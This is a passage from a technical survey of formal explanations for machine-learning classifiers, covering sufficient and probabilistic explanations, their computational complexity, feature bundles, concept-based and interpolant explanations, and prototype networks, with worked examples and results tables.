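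If $\epsilon$ is small enough, the explanation is empty, which means that no change within the region can alter the decision. That may be exactly what an engineer wants to know, but it doesn't show which features the decision depends on. Cooper and Amgoud list "non-triviality" among the properties that explanations should have, and it rules out empty explanations as uninformative.

Raising $\epsilon$ until the explanation is no longer empty is an obvious remedy, but the result can mislead. In the hundred-vote example, the minimum explanation at $\epsilon = 0.101$ has one vote, and any of the hundred votes would work. A reader who sees only "vote 37" would think that vote 37 is special. Giving explanations at several values of $\epsilon$ would be less misleading, because they would show the length rising from 0 to 50 between 0.1 and 0.2.

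### Leaving out impossible inputs

Known constraints between features exclude only inputs that can't occur, whereas a distance limit also excludes realistic inputs if they are far away. Suppose that in the five-feature example everyone who answers "yes" on b also answers "yes" on c. Then {b} alone is sufficient, because b and c together earn 4 points. Without this rule, the explanation needs both features. If the rule is true, the reader loses nothing, since {b} covers exactly the same possible applications as {b,c}.

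Write $\varphi(x)$ for the statement that the input $x$ obeys all the known rules. The definition of a sufficient explanation becomes

$$\forall x \in \mathbb{F}:\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in S} x_i = v_i\Big] \rightarrow \big[\varphi(x) \rightarrow \kappa(x) = \kappa(v)\big].$$

The rule shortens the explanation by eliminating contrastive sets. Changing a, c and d to "no" used to alter the decision, but now c can't become "no" while b stays "yes". This also eliminates {a,c,e}. The remaining minimal contrastive sets are {a,b,c}, {a,b,d} and {a,b,e}, which all contain b.

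In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) use the training data to find rules that link features. Their program removes the column with the decisions and treats each remaining feature in turn as the one to predict. A solver then lists short if-then rules that hold without exception in the data. In a table of census records, for example, everyone listed as a husband or wife is married, so an explanation that cites "husband" doesn't need to cite "married".

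They tested the rules on decision lists, boosted trees and binarized neural networks, in which every weight and every hidden neuron's output is either 1 or −1. The table gives the average size of the smallest explanations for the binarized networks.

| Data | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 7.51 | 3.00 |
| Compas (reoffending) | 4.40 | 2.79 |
| Lending | 4.36 | 2.49 |
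| Recidivism | 7.01 | 4.01 |

For binarized networks, the average time per explanation across all the data sets also fell, from 196 to 152 milliseconds. Contrastive sets grew because some changes were no longer possible. On the income data, the average size of the smallest ones rose from 1.40 to 2.15 features. Yu and colleagues consider this an improvement, because many of the shorter sets described people who could not exist.

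Rules without exceptions in the training data can have exceptions elsewhere, and an explanation that relies on a rule is not guaranteed to hold for a person who breaks it. On new data the rules were correct more than 99 per cent of the time on average, but the program found about 2,000 rules per data set. If 2,000 rules each fail for 1 per cent of new people, the average person breaks 20 of them, although the failures may be concentrated in a few unusual people.

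Yu and colleagues therefore added a step that lists the rules behind each explanation. It removes the rules one at a time and checks whether the explanation is still sufficient without each one. The reader can then judge a few rules instead of 2,000. But if we count these rules as part of the explanation, the saving in length is smaller.

Rules can also produce explanations that are correct but odd. In another example from Yu and colleagues, a classifier accepts an application if at least two of its three answers are "yes", and the answers are "yes", "yes", "no". Suppose the rule is that the third answer is "no" only when the first two are "yes". The third answer is then a minimal explanation by itself, so the program could report that the classifier accepted the application because of its only "no".

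Cooper and Amgoud's coverage test would discard this explanation because it applies to only one possible input, while "yes" on the first question applies to three, including that one. But checking that no other explanation has wider coverage is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, as is finding the smallest explanation of a neural network.

To save time, Cooper and Amgoud consider checking an explanation only against a list of known inputs, such as the training data. The time then grows in proportion to the number of inputs on the list and the square of the number of features, and the explanations may be shorter. However, explanations of different decisions can contradict each other. For example, if the list contains no platypus, the explanation for a mouse could be that it is a mammal because it feeds its young milk, and the explanation for an eagle could be that it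 is not a mammal because it lays eggs. These explanations contradict each other when applied to a platypus, which does both.

### Allowing a small chance of error

Instead of ruling out unlikely inputs altogether, we can count them and accept a few exceptions. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, define a set $S$ as $\delta$-relevant if

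$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\kappa(x) = \kappa(v) \ \big|\ x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in S\big] \ge \delta.$$

Here $D$ is the distribution from which we draw the free features. Wäldchen and colleagues use the uniform distribution, in which every combination of values is equally likely. Later writers call this kind of explanation a "probabilistic explanation". When $\delta = 1$ and $D$ is uniform, the definition matches that of a sufficient explanation.

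In the five-feature example, suppose we fix b and toss a fair coin for each of the other four answers, which gives 16 equally likely combinations. The classifier accepts all eight with "yes" on a. Among the eight with "no" on a, the answers on c, d and e must add 2 more points, which happens in five cases. The set {b} therefore keeps the decision with probability 13/16, or about 81 per cent.

| Features fixed | Probability of acceptance |
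|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| d | 75% |
| b | 81% |
| d and e | 88% |
| b and c | 100% |
| a | 100% |

With c fixed instead of b, the probability is also 81 per cent. So if 80 per cent is good enough, a program that would have returned {c,d,e} can return {c}.

### Why the deletion procedure can fail

In this example, fixing another "yes" never lowers the probability of acceptance, but with other classifiers, fixing a feature can make the decision less certain. Suppose a classifier with two yes/no features returns 0 for the input (1,0) and 1 for the other three inputs, and the input to explain is (1,1). With nothing fixed, three of the four inputs get class 1, so the probability of that class is 3/4. Fixing the first feature at 1 leaves only (1,0) and (1,1), so the probability falls to 1/2. If only the second feature is fixed at 1, the probability is 1.

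Suppose we require a probability of 0.7 and run the deletion procedure, starting with the second feature. Freeing it leaves only the first feature fixed, which gives a probability of 1/2, so the procedure keeps the second feature. It then frees the first feature and stops with the second as its explanation. But the empty set has a probability of 3/4, so the second feature could now be freed too. This cannot happen with a full guarantee, where a feature that the procedure has kept never becomes removable later.

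Going through the features again until none can be removed solves part of the problem. The result is locally minimal, meaning that no single feature can be removed, but removing several at once may still work. Suppose two features have ten equally likely values each, and the classifier accepts unless exactly one of them equals 1. For the input (1,1), the probability of acceptance is 10 per cent if only one feature is fixed and 82 per cent if neither is. If we require 80 per cent, the set of both features is locally minimal, although the empty set also qualifies.

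### How hard the problem is

Wäldchen and colleagues proved that it is extremely hard to decide whether a $\delta$-relevant set with at most $k$ features exists. The problem is complete for the complexity class $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$ whenever $1/2 \le \delta < 1$. A program may have to try a huge number of sets and, for each one, count the inputs that leave the decision unchanged. One counterexample isn't enough to reject a set, since exceptions are now allowed. The proof is about logic circuits, but a ReLU network can imitate any such circuit, so the problem is at least as hard for networks.

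*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) connects finding the smallest relevant set with data compression, where the aim is to store as little as possible while keeping the error below a limit. For yes/no inputs and decisions, the error is half the probability that the decision changes. This shows that the two problems are essentially the same, but it doesn't make either easier.

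The counting is the easier part to relax. Wäldchen and colleagues consider a version in which a program only has to distinguish sets with a probability of at least $\delta$ from sets whose probability is clearly lower, which it can do by random sampling. By a standard bound, about 3,700 random inputs are enough to distinguish a probability of 95 per cent from one of 90 per cent with at most a 1 per cent chance of error, whatever the size of the network.

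Finding a small set remains hard even then. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no fast program can guarantee a set within a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ of the smallest size, where $d$ is the number of features and $\alpha$ is any positive number. Returning all the features gives a set at most $d$ times the smallest size, unless the empty set qualifies. In the worst case, then, a fast program can guarantee hardly any improvement over returning the whole input.

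### Results for decision trees

Counting is easy in a decision tree because every input follows exactly one path through the tree's tests on the features. A program can find how many inputs follow a path by multiplying together the number of values the path allows for each feature. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) gives a small tree with three features that take 4, 4 and 2 values. A full guarantee for the paper's example requires fixing two features. If only the third feature is fixed, 16 inputs remain. Three paths to the original decision account for 3, 3 and 9 of them, and a path to the other decision accounts for the last one. The probability of the original decision is therefore 15/16, or about 94 per cent.

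Izza and colleagues used a solver to find the smallest probabilistic explanations and ran a fast version of the deletion procedure. The table gives the average number of features in the solver's explanations, counting only inputs that needed more than seven features for a full guarantee.

| Data | Inputs | Full guarantee | At least 95% | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails (spambase) | 254 | 10.0 | 5.1 | 3.1 |
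| Chess endgames | 86 | 9.0 | 7.8 | 5.8 |
| Incomes | 160 | 8.2 | 7.3 | 6.4 |
| Letters of the alphabet | 361 | 8.9 | 8.7 | 8.4 |
| Soybean diseases | 184 | 8.6 | 8.5 | 7.9 |

For spam, allowing exceptions in up to 5 per cent of cases halved the length of the explanations, which held with an average probability of 95.9 per cent. The same allowance barely shortened the explanations for letters and soybeans. A weaker guarantee shortens an explanation only if some of its features are there to exclude rare cases. For letters, the average probability was still 99.5 per cent when only 95 per cent was required, and removing one more feature would probably have lowered it below 95 per cent.

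The fast procedure did nearly as well as the solver. For the long letter explanations at the 95 per cent setting, the solver took 220 seconds on average and the fast procedure about a hundredth of a second, and both returned 8.7 features on average. Failures like those in the two constructed examples therefore seem to be rare in trained trees. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, cite results in which 99.8 per cent of the fast procedure's explanations of decision trees were minimal in the full sense.

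A longer paper, *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022), extends the approach to naive Bayes classifiers, which multiply a separate probability for each feature, and to several kinds of decision diagram. Counting is manageable for all of these models because of their structure, which neural networks lack.

### What works for neural networks

In 2023, *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* judged it unlikely that probabilistic methods would ever scale to deep networks. Researchers have since made progress, mostly by changing the problem they try to solve.

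Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva look only for locally minimal sets and estimate counts instead of computing them exactly. One of their algorithms uses a program that counts solutions approximately, and the other uses random samples with a bound on the chance of error. On binarized networks, their explanations were between one third and two thirds shorter than explanations with a full guarantee, a reduction similar to the best results for trees. These networks have hidden layers but are much simpler than the ones that classify photographs.

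Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) treat the network as a black box that answers queries, so its internal structure doesn't matter. The user sets the maximum number of features, and the program looks for the explanation with the smallest error within that limit. The explanation gives each chosen feature a weight, and the weighted sum must equal the network's output for the input being explained. In one of their examples, a model sets an interest rate of 8 per cent, with low debt contributing −3 points and a short credit history +11. The weights show that one feature lowers the rate and the other raises it, which a plain list of features would not show.

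The error that matters to the reader is the average difference between the model's output for this input and its output for other inputs with the same weighted sum. Koriche and colleagues proved that minimising this error is at least as hard for neural networks as the problem that Wäldchen and colleagues studied. They therefore minimise a simpler error, the average squared difference between the weighted sum and the model's output over a sample of inputs. The sample contains variations of the original input, whose features must be yes/no statements. The user sets a number $\sigma$ that controls how close the variations stay to the original. Each feature changes with a probability of 50 per cent when $\sigma = 0$ and 12 per cent when $\sigma = 2$.

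For an explanation with at most $k$ features, the two errors satisfy

$$\text{error for the reader} \ \le\ (1 + e^{-\sigma})^k \times \text{simpler error}.$$

The factor comes from the probability that $k$ given features all keep their values, which is $(1 + e^{-\sigma})^{-k}$. In the worst case, all of the simpler error falls on the variations that agree with the explanation, so the bound is the simpler error divided by this probability. With five features and a simpler error of 0.02, the bound is 0.64 for $\sigma = 0$, which is almost useless, but 0.04 for $\sigma = 2$. The method gives good guarantees only near the original input, so it weakens the guarantee in both ways at once.

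In tests with various settings, these explanations had a lower error for the reader than LIME's. The results apply to any network whose inputs can be turned into yes/no statements. The method doesn't guarantee that the error will be small. If a decision depends on 400 pixels, the best explanation with five features may still be poor.

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, avoid this difficulty by explaining a network's behaviour as a whole. Their global explanation is a set of features chosen so that fixing them at an input's values keeps that input's decision with a high enough probability, averaged over randomly chosen inputs. In the two-feature example, with all four inputs equally likely, this average is 62.5 per cent with nothing fixed, 75 per cent with either feature fixed and 100 per cent with both. Fixing the first feature lowers the probability of keeping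 the decision on (1,1), but raises it enough on other inputs to increase the average.

Bassan and colleagues prove that fixing more features never lowers the average, so the deletion procedure works again. If the inputs come from a fixed data set, a program can find a minimal global explanation in polynomial time, even for a neural network. It can also find a set whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest in polynomial time. The corresponding problems remain hard for a single decision. An auditor can use a global explanation to learn which features a network relies on in general, but an applicant cannot use it to learn the reason for a particular refusal.

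Using a fixed data set also has a drawback. If no other image in the data has the same values on the chosen pixels, the probability that the decision stays the same is 100 per cent, whatever the network does. The chosen pixels then qualify as an explanation only because the data contain no counterexample, as with the missing platypus.

### Exceptions and distributions

The most serious objection to probabilistic explanations is that the exceptions may be the cases that matter. Koriche and colleagues give the example of an approved loan. A full guarantee might need six conditions, on income, debt, citizenship, credit history, employment and the age of the account. A shorter explanation includes only income and debt, and 2 per cent of the applicants who meet both conditions are refused. If the refused applicants are all non-citizens, the omitted citizenship condition is the one an auditor was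 looking for.

Exceptions often have something in common, because they depend on the features the explanation leaves out. In the five-feature example, {b} fails for 3 of 16 combinations, and all three have "no" on both a and c. The 81 per cent figure therefore averages over very different groups, and an applicant with "yes" on b and "no" on a and c has only a 25 per cent chance of acceptance. A probabilistic guarantee also does not protect against people who choose their inputs deliberately, such as someone trying to get spam past a filter.

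The probability also depends on the distribution, even when the classifier, the input and the explanation stay the same. If each free answer in the example is "yes" with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5, {b} keeps the decision 99.8 per cent of the time. If that probability is 0.1, {b} keeps the decision only 20 per cent of the time. The uniform distribution is a particularly poor choice for images, because almost all the pictures it produces look like static. An explanation could hold for 99 per cent of these pictures and still fail for most real photographs.

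Defenders of the method answer that the realistic alternative is often worse. Izza and colleagues note that formal explanations with a full guarantee can be too long to use, while popular short explanations have no guarantee. In their experiments on decision trees, the Anchors program explained spam decisions with an average of 6.3 features, and fixing those features preserved the decision with a probability of only 63 per cent. The fast deletion procedure averaged 3.8 features and 96.5 per cent. Both probabilities assume uniform inputs, whereas Anchors had learned from the real data, so the comparison favours the deletion procedure. But when the researchers gave Anchors uniform data as well, its explanations grew to 28 features and the probability was still only 65 per cent.

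Izza and colleagues use the uniform distribution because they assume that every input is possible and don't want to guess which are more likely. Koriche and colleagues let the user choose the distribution through $\sigma$, and Bassan and colleagues allow the data to serve as the distribution, which preserves the links between features. Users can also raise $\delta$ when mistakes would be serious.

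These replies are convincing when the alternative is an explanation whose error nobody has measured. They are less convincing against a longer explanation with a full guarantee, because a reader told "98 per cent" still doesn't know who the other 2 per cent are. Describing the exceptions would help more than raising the percentage. In the five-feature example, "yes on b, unless a and c are both no" always holds. It mentions one more feature than {b,c}, but it also covers applications that {b,c} does not, such as those with "yes" on a and b and "no" on c. A list of fixed features can't express "unless", so a statement like this needs a richer language.

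## Explanations in larger units or richer statements

An explanation can keep its full guarantee with fewer items if each item contains more information. An item might be a patch of pixels, an object the network has recognised, or a condition such as "b is yes, unless a and c are both no". Larger units shorten the list but often fix more features than necessary. Richer conditions can cover more inputs, but each one takes longer to read.

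### Bundles of features

Bassan and Katz divide the features into non-overlapping groups called bundles. For an image, a bundle could be a patch of neighbouring pixels. A bundle explanation is a set of bundles that guarantees the decision as long as every feature in them keeps its value. Together, the features in those bundles are a sufficient explanation in the ordinary sense, so the guarantee is just as strong. The deletion procedure is the same except that it frees a whole bundle at each step.

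If the bundles in the five-feature example are {a,b} and {c,d,e}, they are worth 6 and 4 points. Either is sufficient by itself, so the explanation contains only one bundle. That bundle could be {a,b}, where a would be enough without b, or {c,d,e}, where all three features are necessary.

Bundles can also fix more features than the explanation needs. Suppose the hundred-vote classifier requires 11 "yes" votes and the votes come in ten bundles of ten. One bundle is too few, so the explanation needs two, which fix 20 votes, nine more than necessary. If the classifier requires 90 votes, nine bundles replace 90 single votes and fix no extra ones.

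Bassan and Katz repeated their experiment on digits and clothing using image segments as bundles. A standard algorithm divided each image into segments, and LIME ranked them so that the program could try the least important first.

| | Digits, pixels | Digits, segments | Clothing, pixels | Clothing, segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs finished within an hour | 16% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average time | 3,264.5 s | 115.3 s | 140.8 s | 119.6 s |
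| Pixels fixed, relative to a lower bound for any explanation | 1.61 | 5.13 | 1.23 | 1.62 |
| Pixels fixed, relative to a lower bound for explanations made of these segments | – | 1.49 | – | 1.15 |

With segments, every run finished and readers had fewer items to look at, but the explanations fixed more pixels. The rise from 1.61 to 5.13 overstates this increase because the lower bound used with segments is looser. If a segment can change the decision by itself, that bound counts only one of its pixels, even if several are necessary.

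Bassan and Katz found the explanations made of segments "less complex and more comprehensible", based on their own inspection of example pictures. They chose examples of confident decisions because such decisions have smaller explanations, and they didn't test whether other readers agreed.

They leave for future work another definition, in which the features of a free bundle may change only together. This would shorten some explanations by weakening the guarantee. In the parity example, where the classifier accepts an even number of "yes" votes, the only sufficient explanation contains all 100 votes. If the votes form 50 pairs and both votes in a pair must change together, no permitted change affects the decision, so the explanation is empty.

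### Separating perception from reasoning

Neuro-symbolic systems have meaningful units by design, whereas image segments needn't correspond to anything a person would name. In these systems, a neural network recognises objects and a program applies explicit rules to them. Paul, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI*, explain such a system in two steps. They first find a minimal set of recognised objects that guarantees the program's answer, then a minimal set of pixels for each of those objects, ignoring the rest of the image.

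In one example, the system takes images of two handwritten binary numbers, 000 and 101, and outputs that the first is not greater than the second. The leading digits guarantee this, because a three-digit binary number that starts with 0 is at most 3 and one that starts with 1 is at least 4. Only two of the six digit images therefore need an explanation in pixels.

Paul and colleagues also tested a puzzle on a grid of 25 cells, in which the system finds the length of the shortest path to a flag that avoids eight ghosts. On average, about 4.4 cells were enough to explain the answer. The pixel explanations used 1,617 of the image's 10,000 pixels when the remaining pixels could take any value, and 1,033 when changes were limited to a distance of 0.2. A reader can rely on the four or five cells and check the pixels only if the network may have misread one of those cells.

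The division also makes verification easier, because a small network processes one cell at a time. Networks that Paul and colleagues trained to solve the same tasks from the whole image were too large for their verifier. However, the method doesn't suit ordinary image classifiers, because it requires the network to process each part of the input separately, so that a change in one cell cannot affect how it processes another.

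Paul and colleagues prove that the combined list of pixels is minimal among explanations built in these two steps, but a list for the whole system could be shorter. Suppose the program only checks whether a digit is at least 5, and the network classifies an image as a 7. The two-step explanation must guarantee that the network outputs 7, although fewer pixels might guarantee an output between 5 and 9.

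The network's readings must also match the meanings the program assigns to them. In the tests with binary numbers, the network learned only from whether the program's final answer was right, without labels for individual digits. This works when the question is which number is greater, because a network that swapped 0 and 1 would give wrong answers. If the question were whether the two numbers are equal, the swapped network would always give the right answer, but the explanations would have 0 and 1 reversed.

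### Concepts with human names

Most image networks have no separate reasoning step, so researchers have to look for concepts inside the network. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) split a network into two parts. The first turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and the second uses the vector to choose a class. They assume that each concept, such as "forest", corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors. To find the direction, they run several captions about the concept through CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space, and average the results. A linear map translates between the network's vectors and CLIP's.

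The program erases a concept by adjusting the vector until the concept's strength is zero. A set of concepts is sufficient if the decision stays the same whichever of the other concepts the program erases. With a vocabulary of 300 concepts, there are far too many combinations to check. Canizales and colleagues therefore assume that restoring an erased concept never changes the network's decision away from the original one. Under this assumption, the program can erase all the other concepts together and check the decision once.

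The resulting guarantee is much narrower than one about pixels, because it covers only the vectors produced by erasing concepts from one image's vector. It also depends on an assumption that experiments support but nobody has proved for these networks. Erasing is imprecise, because removing one concept can change the strength of others. One of the three erasing methods often changed the decisions of one type of network even when it erased nothing.

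The explanations can be very short. "Harbour" is sufficient for some photographs of ships, and "forest" for some photographs of deer. Explanations with one or two concepts tended to apply to more images than longer ones. But one image can have many explanations. For satellite pictures of lakes that a network mistook for pasture, one combination of methods found an average of more than 10,000 sufficient explanations per image. Canizales and colleagues deal with this by choosing explanations that many images share. For each of the four groups of images they discuss in detail, at least one of the erasing methods gave a set of five or fewer explanations that covered every image in the group.

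Some of the concepts are puzzling. For satellite pictures of annual crops, "fairy" and "coal" were each sufficient alone, and both were among the five explanations that applied to the most images. For pictures of lakes that the network mistook for forest, one of the top explanations was "smoke, rat and duck". The network might rely on irrelevant evidence, which the method is partly meant to detect. Or the direction labelled "fairy" might respond to something else in satellite pictures, such as a texture.

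The formal check can't settle which is true, because it concerns directions in the space of vectors and would give the same result if someone swapped the labels. Canizales and colleagues asked a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, which concepts were relevant to each class. This tests whether fairies are relevant to crops, but not whether the direction labeled "fairies" represents fairies. They acknowledge that the odd explanations for one type of network may come from the linear map to CLIP rather than from the network's logic.

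So nobody guarantees that a concept matches its label. Evidence that it does would have to come from images that people have labelled. One of the erasing methods, LEACE, uses such labels and provably prevents any linear classifier from detecting the concept afterwards. But LEACE is slow, and the program found no sufficient explanations with it for any of the four groups within its limits. An alternative is to show readers an example instead of a word. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) does this by using prototypes as its units, which are stored vectors taken from training images.

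### Ranges of allowed values

The items in an explanation can also become richer while the features stay the same. An ordinary explanation fixes each of its features at one value, which is often more precise than necessary. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023), in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, replace "height is 1.825 m" with a statement such as "height is between 1.75 m and 1.84 m". An inflated explanation consists of a minimal explanation $S$ and, for each feature $i$ in it, a set of allowed values $E_i$ that includes the present one:

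$$\forall x \in \mathbb{F}:\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in S} x_i \in E_i\Big] \rightarrow \kappa(x) = \kappa(v).$$

Each set $E_i$ must be as large as possible, so that adding any further value would break the guarantee.

In an example from Izza and colleagues, a student's final score is the larger of the project mark and the sum of 30 per cent of the quiz mark, 60 per cent of the exam mark and 10 per cent of the homework mark. All marks run from 0 to 10, and a final score of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B. A student with 5 in the quiz, 10 in the exam, 5 for homework and 8 for the project gets a B. One minimal explanation is "quiz 5 and project 8". The inflated version is "quiz from 0 to 6.6 and project from 7 to 8.8". Even with full marks in the exam and for homework, a quiz mark of 6.6 gives a sum of 8.98, which is still below 9.

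Both explanations mention two features, but the inflated one covers far more students. Each feature with $d_i$ possible values multiplies the fraction of inputs covered by $|E_i|/d_i$ instead of $1/d_i$. For marks on a continuous scale, the lengths of the ranges replace the counts. The ranges in the example cover $0.66 \times 0.18$, or about 12 per cent, of all combinations of marks, while exact marks of 5 and 8 cover practically none.

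The added length is easier to see with categories. Izza and colleagues describe a classifier that rates a young driver of a red car as an accident risk. The plain explanation is "young and red", which lists two values and covers one of the 18 combinations of age group and colour. The inflated one is "young or senior, and red, blue, green or black", which lists six values and covers eight combinations. Here a reader could shorten the inflated explanation to "not an ordinary adult, and not silver or white".

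To inflate an explanation, a program tries adding one value at a time and uses a verifier to check whether the guarantee still holds. For numeric features, it extends the range in small steps or by binary search. Izza and colleagues tested this on random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. On a spam email dataset with 57 features, explanations had 18.9 features on average, and inflating them raised the average time from 0.15 to 0.94 seconds. Each check is harder for neural networks, and the number of checks grows with the number of values to try.

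### Conditions that relate features

A separate range for each feature can't express a trade-off between features. In a version of the five-feature example, the answers are numbers from 0 to 1, all currently 1, and the classifier requires 3.5 points. The set {b,c} is a minimal explanation worth 4 points, which leaves half a point to spare. A program that inflates b first will let it fall to 0.75, which uses up the half point and forces c to stay at 1. Splitting the half point equally lets both fall to 0.875, and these ranges cover 1/64 of all combinations of b and c. The condition $b + c \ge 1.75$ covers 1/32, twice as many as any pair of ranges can.

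Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, compute conditions like this for neural networks. Their explanation is any formula $\varphi$ that guarantees a class $c$:

$$\forall x \in \mathbb{F}:\ \varphi(x) \rightarrow \kappa(x) = c.$$

They obtain the formula by Craig interpolation, a technique from logic. It starts from two contradictory statements, one that the input has its present values and the other that the network assigns the input to another class. A solver proves the contradiction, and the program extracts a third statement, called an interpolant, from the proof. The interpolant follows from the first statement, contradicts the second, and mentions only the input features. Every input that satisfies it therefore gets the original class. *Bayesian Interpolants as Explanations for Neural Inferences* (2020) had already applied a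 statistical version of the idea to a network's hidden layers.

In the example with 3.5 points, the proof might be that b and c together earn 4 points, the other answers cannot earn less than 0, and rejection requires a total below 3.5. A strict interpolant keeps only what the proof used about the input, which is $b + c \ge 2$. Since neither answer can exceed 1, this fixes both at their present values. A looser interpolant rules out only the values that would allow rejection, which gives $b + c \ge 1.75$. Both conditions come from the same proof, and other algorithms produce conditions in between.

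Labbaf and colleagues compared three kinds of explanation on a network with 50 hidden neurons that predicts heart attack risk from 13 features. The table counts each equality or inequality as one term. A feature is relaxed if the explanation no longer fixes it at its original value.

| Explanation | Features relaxed | Terms | Solver calls | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed values | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 s |
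| Ranges | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 s |
| Interpolant | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 s |

The interpolants were the fastest to compute because they needed only one solver call, but they had more than five times as many terms as the explanations with ranges. A single term can also relate several features, such as age and cholesterol. Although the interpolants relaxed every feature, pairwise comparisons showed that each kind of explanation covered some inputs that the other did not. A program can start from the ranges and generalise them by interpolation, which guarantees that the result covers at least as much as the ranges. This produced 63.5 terms on average and took 2.53 seconds.

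For a digit network with 200 hidden neurons, most of the interpolation algorithms gave 209 terms on average. One term can be a weighted sum of hundreds of pixels, so an explanation with 209 terms can be much longer than a list of 200 pixels. The most conservative algorithm left every pixel at its original value and gave 927 terms, while the least conservative gave 67,331.

Removing unnecessary terms can make formulas much shorter, but it can also take too long. In the heart attack model, removing terms until removing any more would break the guarantee cut one type of interpolant from 51.0 terms to 3.8. The shorter formula covers at least as many inputs because it has fewer conditions. However, the average time rose from 0.04 to 16.77 seconds. For a network with three hidden layers that estimates obesity levels, this full simplification did not finish within the two hours allowed for the data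 set. On digits, even a less thorough simplification ran out of time for every algorithm except the most cautious one, whose formulas it didn't shorten.

### Deeper networks and very large formulas

Interpolation becomes slow in deep networks because each ReLU neuron gives the solver two cases to consider. Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, reduce this work by using the neurons' behaviour on the input being explained. Their method can tell the solver to try the case that holds for this input first, which changes the order of the search but not what the solver has to prove. It can also fix a neuron to that case, which removes the other case from the problem.

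Fixing neurons changes the network, so the explanation needs extra conditions to remain valid. In an example from Kolárik and colleagues, three inputs range from 0 to 4, and two hidden neurons compute the sums

$$2x_1 + x_3 \qquad \text{and} \qquad x_2 - x_1 - x_3$$

before applying ReLU. The network chooses class 1 if the first neuron's output is at least four times the second's. For the input (1, 1, 3), the sums are 5 and −3, so the outputs are 5 and 0 and the network chooses class 1. Fixing both neurons replaces the first output with its sum and the second with zero. The program then adds the conditions under which these replacements are correct:

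$$2x_1 + x_3 > 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad x_2 \le x_1 + x_3.$$

The simplified network and the original compute the same outputs on every input that meets the two conditions, so a guarantee for one holds for the other on those inputs. Here the two conditions alone guarantee class 1, and they cover five sixths of all possible inputs. An explanation with fixed values also needs two items, such as $x_1 = 1$ and $x_3 = 3$, but it covers only a line through the cube of possible inputs.

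Kolárik and colleagues found that fixing neurons made explanations broader, even though the explanations then apply only where those neurons behave as they do on the original input. They tested networks with one to four layers trained on heart attack data. Every explanation they obtained by guiding alone was contained in the one they obtained by fixing all neurons. They suggest that the simpler constraints are easier for interpolation to generalise.

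The earlier interpolation method always timed out on networks with more than a few layers. The new methods produced explanations for much deeper networks, with up to 14 layers in tests on images. Fixing every neuron was fastest on the medical data and traffic signs but ran into time limits on deeper networks for digits and small photographs. A hybrid method worked better on those networks. It finds an adversarial example, leaves neurons free if they switch on or off between the original input and that example, and fixes the rest.

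These explanations can take up tens or hundreds of megabytes, compared with a few kilobytes for those from VeriX. This is probably because VeriX only has to list pixels and their values, whereas fixing all the neurons in a network with 14 hidden layers of 50 neurons adds 700 conditions. Written in terms of the input, each condition can have a separate weight for every one of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image. That makes about two million weights, and an exact fraction can take many digits. For images, guiding without fixing gave even larger formulas with most interpolation algorithms.

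Nobody can read such a formula, but a program can use it to draw pictures. For images of digits, Kolárik and colleagues compute in a few seconds how far the pixels can darken while the image still satisfies the formula. With their explanations, large parts of the image could darken, whereas with VeriX only a few isolated pixels turned black. They conclude that the size of the formulas doesn't prevent people from interpreting them. However, the darkened image is only one of the inputs that the formula covers. If the formula is a list of linear inequalities that must all hold, it also covers every blend of the original and darkened images. The picture still doesn't show what happens if some pixels darken and others brighten.

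For tabular data, researchers can plot an explanation two features at a time, but these plots can make it look more general than it is. Labbaf and colleagues use projections, which mark a pair of values as covered if at least one choice of values for the other features satisfies the formula. They warn that one type of explanation fills the whole plot without covering every input. This also happens in the example with three input features, where every pair of values for $x_1$ and $x_2$ satisfies the conditions when $x_3$ is 4. The projection onto $x_1$ and $x_2$ is therefore filled, although the explanation leaves out a sixth of all inputs.

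## Explanations by prototypes and why they ran to thousands of items

A prototype network classifies an image by comparing parts of it with stored parts of training images. Its explanations take the form "this part of the picture looks like that part of a known sparrow". Researchers at CEA List, a French research institute, computed how many of these comparisons it takes to guarantee a decision. They often needed hundreds and sometimes tens of thousands, even though prototypes seem a promising way to shorten formal explanations because they use much larger units than pixels.

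### How a prototype network classifies an image

The best-known design is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2018). They trained it on CUB200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. It classifies a photograph in four steps.

1. An image encoder, made of ordinary convolutional layers, turns the 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 vectors. Each of these 49 vectors describes one patch of the image in 128, 256 or 512 numbers.
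2. The network compares every patch with every prototype. A prototype is a stored vector of the same length, and each species has ten, which makes 2,000 in all.
3. For each prototype, the network keeps only the best match among the 49 patches. The similarity of this match is the prototype's activation.
4. A linear layer multiplies each activation by a weight for each species and adds up the results. The species with the highest total is the decision.

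The similarity depends on the distance $d$ between the two vectors:

$$\text{sim} = \log\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \epsilon}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that keeps the result finite when the vectors are identical, not the size of a perturbation region. The similarity is about 0.69 at a distance of 1 and about 0.06 at a distance of 4.

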